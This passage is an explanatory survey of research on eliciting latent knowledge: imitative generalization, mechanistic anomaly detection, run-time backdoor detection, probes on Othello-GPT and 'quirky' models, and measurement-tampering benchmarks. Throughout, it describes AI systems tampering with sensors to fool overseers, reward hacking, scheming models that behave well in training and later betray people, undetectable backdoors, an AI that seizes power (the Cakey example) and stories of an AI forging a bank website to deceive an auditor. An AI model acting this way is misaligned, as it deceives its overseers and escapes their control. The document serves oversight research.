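Barnes relates the annotated network to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a model, study what it has learned and use that knowledge without deploying the model. People would do the tasks themselves, so no AI agent would be acting in the world, and they could inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. Microscope AI starts with an ordinary network and then tries to make it understandable, whereas imitative generalization searches only among things people can already understand. Both fail if no understandable version of the knowledge exists. As a partial example, Barnes cites the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the neurons and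 layers in several image networks. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, but she says it is hard to tell whether such tools let people use everything a network knows.

### Can people judge a guide?

People often misjudge the plausibility of even simple statements, which is one reason they do experiments. Defenders of the method reply that no source of priors is better than a careful person with AI assistance, and that such a person could adopt a network's own bias if they thought it was better. Even if this is true, the best available judgment may still be poor.

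Large guides make the problem worse. If a guide contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Real claims depend on one another, and people can think about only a few at a time. Checking them in pairs isn't enough. For example, the claims that a four-sided die lands on 1 or 2, on 1 or 3, and on 1 or 4 are each true half the time. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true at once. Checking every pair would miss this contradiction.

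People don't have to estimate such tiny probabilities if they are asked only whether a change makes the guide better or worse. But the right answer may still depend on how the new claim fits with thousands of others.

It is also unclear which knowledge is in the guide and which is in its user. In practice the user is often a model that imitates people, and Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Learning the prior*, asked what would stop this model from storing facts about the data in its own weights, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that the model is rewarded only for predicting what a person with the guide would say, not for predicting the labels, so a fact about huskies helps the search only if it is in the guide. This answers the worry if the imitation is good.

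Even a good imitation can fail on rare occasions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, imagined a model that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average behaviour. That is a weak assurance for an overseer who approves plans one at a time. But Christiano argued that without the guide, overseers wouldn't know enough to recognise a catastrophic answer.

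### Prediction may be cheaper than explanation

If finding a guide costs far more than training an ordinary model, developers will be tempted to do without it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first raises this problem for a simpler plan, in which AI assistants help people do science until they understand everything the predictor understands. Science here means all the usual ways people learn about the world, from reading books to running experiments. Gradient descent improves a network differently, and there is no particular reason to expect science and gradient descent to produce the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the second could easily cost much more to train. Biologists might then learn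 most by training large networks whose workings they didn't understand.

Nobody has shown that explanation must require more resources, and Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might find an argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They next suggest imitative generalization, which would use gradient descent to find the guide, since it finds knowledge so efficiently. But Christiano had already acknowledged that this search looks harder than ordinary training, because it has to improve the guide while another model is learning how people would use it. He considered this an open problem for machine learning and was fairly optimistic about it.

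Language models have since made it more practical to search over text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a language model's written instructions without changing its weights. The program runs a task, has a language model describe what went wrong, and revises the instructions. Reinforcement learning often needs thousands of attempts to learn a new task, partly because each attempt yields only a score. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a written account of an attempt can teach a model more than the attempt's score does, and report that their method can outperform reinforcement learning.

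*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, a safety problem in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Ordinary training leaves the strategy somewhere in the weights. The model's written reasoning may reveal the strategy, but only when a task brings it up, and reading about it doesn't provide a way to remove it. The researchers instead ran GEPA on tasks with flawed scoring, and the resulting instructions described the hacks in plain language. When they deleted those passages, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains.

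One commenter on the work saw big similarities to imitative generalization. In both, a search stores what is learned in text that people can read. But here the text instructs a language model, which can already use the knowledge in its weights, so the text contains only what the search has added. People also don't have to find the text plausible for the search to select it. The text is most useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, who can read the strategies and delete the bad ones. An overseer could not use it to tell whether the model had used a hack on a particular run.

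### When the best guide has no diamonds in it

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a case in which the guide would not help people even if the search were easy and they were good judges. The paper treats a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net and the guide as a change to that net. Ideally the change would add something, such as the behaviour of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the search selects for accurate predictions, and the net that predicts best might have no variable for a diamond. The change might also keep the name "diamond" but alter what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, because the two nets divide the world into different things.

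In his AXRP interview, Christiano imagined a guide that simulates the world atom by atom. Its users could predict where atoms will be, but not where people will be. They could easily search for a plan that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but if they wanted a plan that makes people happy, they might have to settle for one that shows happy people on camera.

The husky example hides this difficulty because the labels include the word "husky", so a guide with no familiar concepts could still predict that label. If someone asked whether the dog was injured, and no photo had a label for that, the guide's predictions wouldn't help. The same problem arises with the question about the diamond whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people, because they can't label those cases correctly.

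Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might still make progress. They compare the situation to one in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the program that runs it and enough computing power to use it. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules without help. People who had the program could watch it produce familiar scenes, and might recognise within a few years which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any net, and they don't have one.

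An overseer with such a guide can run it on a plan and get many numbers, but she still has to find out whether they mean that the diamond is on its pedestal. That is the reporter's job in the SmartVault, and a reporter trained on human labels may again be a human simulator. The rule for translating the numbers would be general, but she would have to apply it to the numbers for each plan.

Christiano reached ELK by this route. He started from the possibility that gradient descent would produce an agent that competently pursued its own goals. He looked for ways to "learn what the agent knows" without creating the agent, and imitative generalization seemed to offer one. He then realized that people might acquire the agent's whole model of the world and still be unable to tell whether its proposed actions were dangerous. If the agent cared about something simple in its own terms, such as what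 a camera records, it could use the model easily while people could not.

This is a worst case, and Christiano and colleagues don't predict it will happen. They think a clean mismatch, such as a model that represents the world only as atoms, is unlikely. They worry more about messier mismatches, in which much of a network's reasoning doesn't correspond to any concept people would recognise. They were also unsure whether finding the right correspondence made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

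They kept imitative generalization as part of a larger plan. Their example is Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes full marks. To avoid this, developers would search for instructions that let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. The best instruction might be to run an opaque physics simulation, so developers would need ELK to learn what the simulation implied about ordinary things, such as whether people were alive. With those answers, people could score the predicted futures and use the scores to train a safer replacement for Cakey.

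## Checking one prediction against an explanation of the whole model

In imitative generalization, people must absorb what a model has learned before they judge its plans. Alternatively, a program could analyse the model's weights and use the result to check a single prediction, without anyone having to understand the general knowledge involved. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contains two early versions of this idea, both meant to make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

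### A reporter that fits one predictor

A direct translator works with only one predictor's variables, but a human simulator would give plausible answers with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this specificity.

Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so the method estimates how hard it is to find a simpler one. Gradient descent starts from the real predictor and searches for the simplest substitute with which the reporter's answers would still look plausible to people. The penalty is then

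complexity of the predictor − complexity of the substitute + complexity of the reporter,

where complexity is the sum of the squared weights. As a made-up example, suppose that a human simulator has a complexity of 10,000 and a direct translator 50,000. Almost any trivial substitute will do for the human simulator, so its substitute counts as zero. The direct translator needs a substitute about as complex as the real predictor, so the first two terms cancel.

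| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor's complexity is 1,000,000 | Penalty if it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,010,000 | 11,000 |

The method favors the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is complex, but not when it is simple. It can add at most the predictor's complexity to the human simulator's penalty, which isn't enough if the predictor is much simpler than the reporter. A human simulator could also store a description of the real predictor and produce nonsense with any other, so that it fits exactly one predictor. Only the stored description would then add to its penalty, bringing it to the same 11,000.

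A predictor can be simple to describe and still do a lot of computation. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to three short rules. A predictor that simulates the grid needs little more than those rules, however many cells it tracks. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognise, and those patterns could be arbitrarily large. The authors still thought specificity was promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they took to be the usual case.

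As with the other training penalties, the predictor's weights only help to choose the reporter.

### Reasons for consistency

People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The direct translator and the human simulator will both give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor links the two facts. For example, a large weight might connect a neuron that represents the diamond being there at 10 minutes to one that represents it being there at 11. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

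*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that training could select a reporter together with the reason why its answers are consistent, and favour reasons that lie in the predictor. The paper doesn't define exactly what a reason is. The crudest candidate is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and observing that the answers are consistent. Even so, the paper says that selecting for reasons was probably the approach that most excited its authors, and over the next year the Alignment Research Center moved almost entirely to that approach.

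### Why the diamond usually appears on camera

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano applies the idea to the prediction itself, without a reporter. Developers begin with trusted inputs, situations where the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The predictions for these inputs follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same over time.

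Christiano wants an explanation of how these particular weights, given inputs of this kind, produce the pattern. Saying that training fitted the model to a world in which diamonds behave like this only accounts for where the weights came from. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms hold a stable arrangement, so the light they reflect looks the same from one frame to the next. The explanation would be less strict than a proof, and people wouldn't read it. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, says in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that it would be in a mathematical language no human will understand.

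A program would then compare new predictions with this explanation. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as the probability that the diamond will look safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the program asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the normal reasons. Suppose, for example, that the average is 0.80 and a new plan scores 0.98. If the plan works by locking the door, so that nobody disturbs the atoms, the normal explanation might account for all of the extra 0.18.

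In Christiano's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The camera shows no change, and the predictor, having predicted the swap, might again give 0.98. The normal explanation doesn't apply, because the atoms did not stay where they were. The image is steady because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation wouldn't apply even to an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

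The program outputs only whether the diamond appears for the normal reason. It doesn't translate the latent state into words, so the overseer doesn't learn whether there was a fake, a hacked camera or something she has no concept for. But the method doesn't require finding "diamond" among the predictor's variables. It uses the weights and the trusted inputs to build one explanation for all plans, then checks the computation on this plan against that explanation. The result also needn't be something the predictor knows, because a predictor can represent the theft in detail without representing that it is unusual.

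This method checks whether the model processes an input in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection checks whether the input itself is unusual. A bizarre plan can therefore pass if the model reaches its prediction in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking plan can fail if the model doesn't.

### Good plans that work for new reasons

Real explanations will combine many mechanisms. Tampering may be one of them even if it never happens in the trusted data, because the model assigns it some probability. Christiano's program doesn't need to identify the bad mechanisms. Developers choose a small threshold that they believe is larger than the combined share of all the bad ones. The program flags the plan if it can leave the new prediction unexplained by discarding mechanisms whose combined share is below that threshold.

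This check can also flag rare but legitimate mechanisms. Christiano thinks such errors are manageable, and worries more about plans that protect the diamond in a new way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, it normally stayed safe because there was no thief. A defence that stops a thief is then as abnormal as a hacked camera. In the earlier example of the 500 safe-looking plans with property X, the program might flag the 10 real defences along with the 490 exploits. The overseer would then do no better than if she had known the rule about X.

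As a possible remedy, Christiano adds a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether no thief comes or a defence stops one, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately, so the sensors then agree for a different reason. A program might learn to accept any plan in which the two sensors agree for the same reason as in the trusted data.

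In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that anyone can correctly separate normal cases from anomalies. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI shoots them down with a swarm it builds itself, and the diamond drops back into place. He finds it hard to believe that a program would treat this as the usual reason for the diamond being in place and still flag tampering. He suspects that even a new type of drill might set off false alarms, though his former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. Neither side can test its view without a working algorithm.

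Matolcsi also describes a later proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half the actions from an honest plan, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If someone deletes half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. A program could therefore delete parts of a plan and look for contradictory predictions. Matolcsi likes the idea but sees several problems. Nobody has worked out how an explanation of the weights would help to choose the deletions. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might fail without producing a contradiction. An honest AI could also appear to be tampering if a robber was attacking the cameras, because deleting half of its defence would leave some cameras under the robber's control.

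### Backdoors at rest and at run time

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. A defender can inspect the model for a backdoor in advance, which means searching for general knowledge in the weights. Alternatively, the defender can check at run time whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor, much as an overseer decides whether to approve a particular plan. Christiano expected run-time detection to be "radically easier" and suggested it as a test for anomaly detection.

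Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal, even if the defender has a complete description of the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study the run-time problem, which they define as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
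2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with f*, which gives a different answer on x* and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a backdoored function and remove the backdoor, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original.

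With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 minus a constant times dε, and is never below 1/2. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose that d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the function she was given, and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. There is at most a one in five chance that the sample includes any input on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the prediction usually matches the original function. She repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the given function's answer. With enough votes, her chance of error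 is provably at most about 0.15%.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers nearly any practical computation. The attacker can scramble the function so that an efficient defender who has both the full program and the trigger can do hardly better than guess. Having the specific input makes detection possible in many situations where inspecting the model without it would fail, but doesn't guarantee detection.

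Their defence for decision trees comes closest to Christiano's original idea. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the bits are random, only about one input in a million reaches any given leaf 20 checks down. An attacker who wants to change the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else needs the trigger to reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original, so it usually reaches one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore apply the general rule that deep leaves are rare to a single input, by following it to its leaf and rejecting it if the leaf is too deep. This takes no longer than using the tree once.

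Similar checks can fail on other kinds of program. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on just one input, the trigger. When the altered formula is given random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checks the gates one at a time would therefore see nothing unusual about the trigger, and would have to rewrite the formula to detect it. By analogy, each activation in a network could look normal even if the computation as a whole did not.

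Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because a deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is some sign that training is over. But that sign is not chosen at random. They are also wary of defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. However, a developer can watch the training, which is an advantage the defender in the game lacks.

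### Tests on small language models

Nobody can yet produce the kind of explanation Christiano wants, so experiments have used simpler substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contains one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

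The trusted data were the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. A typical detector recorded the average activations on the trusted data and how much they varied in each direction, then measured how far each test question's activations were from that average. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random Bob-like case looks more anomalous than a random Alice-like one. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

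This detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied greatly by task. These are averages over all the detectors, for some of the tasks on which both models had learned the two ways of answering:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors separated the two kinds of addition question perfectly in both models, but no detector worked on every task and model. The populations task was an especially tough test because the right answers were nearly all "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. Detection still worked well on Mistral.

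The names may explain some of the success in earlier versions of the task. When the researchers used many names instead of just Alice and Bob, detection on Mistral improved on only one task and often got much worse. The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob agreed as when they disagreed. On Mistral, the distance detector scored 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. The detector was detecting which mode the model was in, so an overseer who rejected every flagged answer would throw away many correct ones.

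Most of these detectors describe what activations usually look like but don't explain how the weights produce an answer. Johnston and colleagues came nearer to an explanation with attribution, which estimates how the answer would change if they altered parts of the computation. Attribution did worse than the activation detectors overall, but it did modestly better than chance in a number of cases where they had failed, so it may pick up something they miss.

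### From single predictions to failure rates

An explanation of a model's weights has to leave some facts unexplained. For example, Matolcsi notes that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the model contains no deeper reason for this. Developers who accept that as a brute fact need a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as another. Matolcsi also questions whether a betrayal would count as abnormal, because a scheming model may behave well in training to gain power and later turn on people for the same reason.

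Christiano, who has since returned to the Alignment Research Center, responded to the point about brute facts in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The Center now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. It would take as given only facts about the outside world that the model learned from data, and would prefer the simplest ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." By contrast, the claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single explanation with roughly as many parameters.

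Anomaly detection has become less central to the Alignment Research Center's work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, lists it as optional. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't explain how it would work, although some colleagues remain optimistic.

The Center is focusing on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights without relying on test runs. For one basic type of network, its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm's guarantee holds on average over possible settings of the weights, but a trained network may have structure that makes it an exception. The researchers therefore hope to record structure as training adds it. Doing so might also defeat the kind of scrambling that makes some backdoors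 undetectable.

If this works, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe before it ever caused one, and train it until the estimate was low enough. The estimate would help a company decide whether to release the model, but the company could not use it to tell which plan saves the diamond and which loses it.

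## Reading a situation from a model's activations

The SmartVault's reporter is imaginary, but researchers have built simple reporters, called probes, for real networks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations on one input and predicts the answer to one fixed question about that input. Board games are a good way to test probes because anyone can check the answers.

### A board the model never saw

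In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4, and the model learned to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board.

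The model's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc depends on every capture since it was placed. To test whether Othello-GPT computes the colours, Li and colleagues ran it on many partial games and recorded the activations at one layer, a vector of 512 numbers. They used an ordinary program to compute from the moves whether each square was empty, black or white, and used the results as training labels.

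A linear probe for one square has three lists of 512 weights, one for each possible answer. For each list, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results, then gives the answer with the highest total. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible, while Othello-GPT's weights stay fixed. The researchers test the probe on activations they kept out of training.

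At every layer, these linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for probes on an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, cut the error to 1.7%. But a more powerful probe may have computed the board itself when the model hadn't, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. On the untrained network, however, nonlinear probes were still wrong about 25% of squares, so they couldn't work out the board from just any record of the moves. They could still have completed a computation that the model had only partly done.

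A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The direction that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next, so no single direction works for black. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. Someone who had tried only the first probes might have concluded that the model hardly tracked the board, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

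In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), researchers repeated the work on larger models. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported what they consider more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

### Editing the board

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model might not use it. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues picked one square and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then ran the rest of the model on the adjusted activations. If the model used this representation, it should now predict the legal moves for the edited board.

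It nearly always did. Counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal moves that it missed, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edit worked even on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activation vector, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit.

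The rules of Othello are in how the weights turn moves into a board and a board into legal moves, which these probes don't read. Nanda and colleagues traced one small part of this in the weights: once someone has played on a square, it is never empty again. They used the first layer's weights to calculate what the network adds to its activations when a move appears in the list. The result pointed away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. This calculation holds for every game and doesn't use any particular game's moves, but finding out from the model which squares are empty in a given game requires running it on that game's moves.

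Othello-GPT has ways to find legal moves besides using its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where it gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations may be enough when few squares are left. The model still used the board representation in late positions, since editing it changed the predictions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors. But an overseer who reads a correct representation can't assume that the decision depended on it entirely.

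### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Othello-GPT's outputs agree with its internal board, so there is little reason to read its activations instead of its answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer some questions incorrectly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which produced 96 quirky models. Like the models in the later anomaly detection tests, these answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For example, under Bob's rules, a model accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, or places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero.

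The experiment imitates a situation in which an overseer can check only some of the answers. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The right answer and the model's output differ only on Bob's questions, so a probe trained on Alice's could learn to track either one.

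In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the right answer when the model gave Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes gave Bob's answer too. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested each probe on the kind of question it was trained on and used the earliest layer where it did nearly as well as at its best layer. An overseer could apply the same rule without knowing the answer to any of Bob's questions.

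They scored the probes by AUROC, this time for telling true items from false ones, and then calculated

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers with Alice in the prompt. On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The same method recovered 89% when the questions didn't also get harder. Anomaly detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

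Some of the 12 sets ask about information in the prompt, while others ask the model to recall a fact from training. Mallen and colleagues don't group their results this way, but they report the best method's score on each set:

| Source of the answer | Question | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Is this review positive? | 92% |
| Prompt | Is this product right? | 88% |
| Prompt | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 86% |
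| Prompt | Is this sum right? | 81% |
| Prompt | Is this square right? | 75% |
| Prompt | Is this sum right, modulo 113? | 73% |
| Prompt | Is this difference right? | 49% |
| Prompt | Is this the answer to a science question, given a passage? | 40% |
| Training | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | 92% |

The other three question sets that rely on recall give no usable figure, so the evidence about recalled facts comes from only one set. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were almost equal, so the ratio is mostly noise. For city populations, the easy questions all had the same answer.

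That set still shows that a probe can read general knowledge. The model learned during training where Sydney is and keeps that knowledge in its weights, but a probe can read it only when the prompt is about Sydney. With a sum, the prompt supplies the numbers and the weights supply the method of adding. In both cases the probe reads the result for the current question, but not the method of adding or the hemisphere of any other city.

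The results depend on the set-up. When the wording varied instead of following a single template, the average share recovered from Mistral 7B across all the probing methods fell from 63% to 41%, though the best method's share fell only from 87% to 83%. Mallen and colleagues also changed as little of each model as they could. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. Bob's errors are a small change to a model that had already learned the right answers. A model that had learned to mislead over a long training run might not represent the truth in a form that is so easy to recover.

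### Which person is the nurse?

Probes for single words aren't enough to recover a scene. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they could find two names and two jobs without showing who has which job. Similarly, in Chalmers's example, finding "kill" and "humans" doesn't show how the two are related. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found a way to combine what such probes detect into propositions.

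The experiments used a language model with 13 billion parameters and short descriptions of two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and so on. Each probe has a direction for every value it can detect. It returns the value whose direction best matches the activations for a word, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Each direction is the average of the activations for that value minus the average over all values.

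The activations for "Greg" and "nurse" also share a kind of tag that marks them as belonging together. To find where the model keeps these tags, Feng and colleagues blended the tags of two people until the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes to the activations that restored the right answers. Swapping two people's tags made the model swap their attributes, so the model does use the tags. The full method assigns each country, job or food that the probes find to the name with the most similar tag.

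Feng and colleagues trained the probes on sentences from a simple template and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the statements the probes recovered with the true ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements on both lists by the number on at least one. If a scene has six true statements and the probes find five of them and add a false one, the score is 5/7, or 71%. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked directly.

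Asking the model is easier, but it depends on the model answering faithfully. Feng and colleagues tested three situations in which it doesn't: a prompt injection (text in the input meant to redirect the model), a backdoor and gender bias. In all three, the statements from the probes matched the description better than the model's answers. For an overseer, this may be the most encouraging result about reading a situation from activations, because the activations contained the facts of the case when the model's output misreported them.

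"Faithful" here means faithful to the text. If the description wrongly calls Greg a nurse, a perfect set of these probes will output "nurse". The probes also cover only the names, countries, jobs and foods on a fixed list. If the last sentence said that Greg had resigned, they could not show it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already decoded simpler information about changing scenes from two language models, tracking the current properties of objects as a text went on. Feng and colleagues hope others will extend their method to changing scenes.

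### The diamond as a Python object

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a vault, which is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then carry out several actions. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

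In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond. In another, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, makes the shine test always return the right number, and rewrites the printed description. The robber takes the diamond. All three measurements are positive in both programs, but the diamond remains only in the first.

The predictor is a language model with 350 million parameters that reads the program and forecasts the measurements. It does this well, with an AUROC of 0.97 on individual measurements. The task is to turn it into a reporter that can tell a real diamond from a fake result. Researchers can train the reporter on a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always right. They also have a larger, untrusted set, but can't see which of its positive results are fake. On the trusted set, "the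 diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" always agree, so a probe trained on it could become a direct translator, which reports the first, or a human simulator, which reports the second. Researchers can measure which of the two it became.

The method that did best on most of the benchmarks uses cases where tampering fooled some measurements but not others. For example, if the object in a vault shines like a diamond but isn't hard, something has interfered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs with conflicting measurements from trusted programs, then applied it to programs where all three measurements were positive. The training used no labelled examples of successful tampering.

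Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but it is hard to tell how far they fell short of the ideal, a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues write in their results that none came close to it, but in their discussion that some almost matched it.

The results are clearer on their other benchmarks. For one of them, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may instead plan to deceive the auditor, for instance by forging a copy of the bank's website. A probe trained on the true labels was nearly perfect, so the activations contained the answer in an easily readable form. No method that lacked those labels came close, and probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, worse than guessing. On a benchmark about whether code was correct, no method beat the baselines.

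In an accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guess that tampering is the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem, but they don't consider their best method robust. The programs are much easier than the imaginary SmartVault in one respect, because the model reads every line of the plan and a patient person could trace what happens to the diamond. Nobody had trained an AI to get past the detectors.

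### What comes in with the labels

The stories show how much a probe depends on its labels. All the probing methods read activations from the same predictor, but the others performed much worse than the probe trained on the true labels. Those labels bring in general knowledge from outside the model. The program that labelled the Othello boards contained the game's rules, and the people who labelled sums knew how to add.

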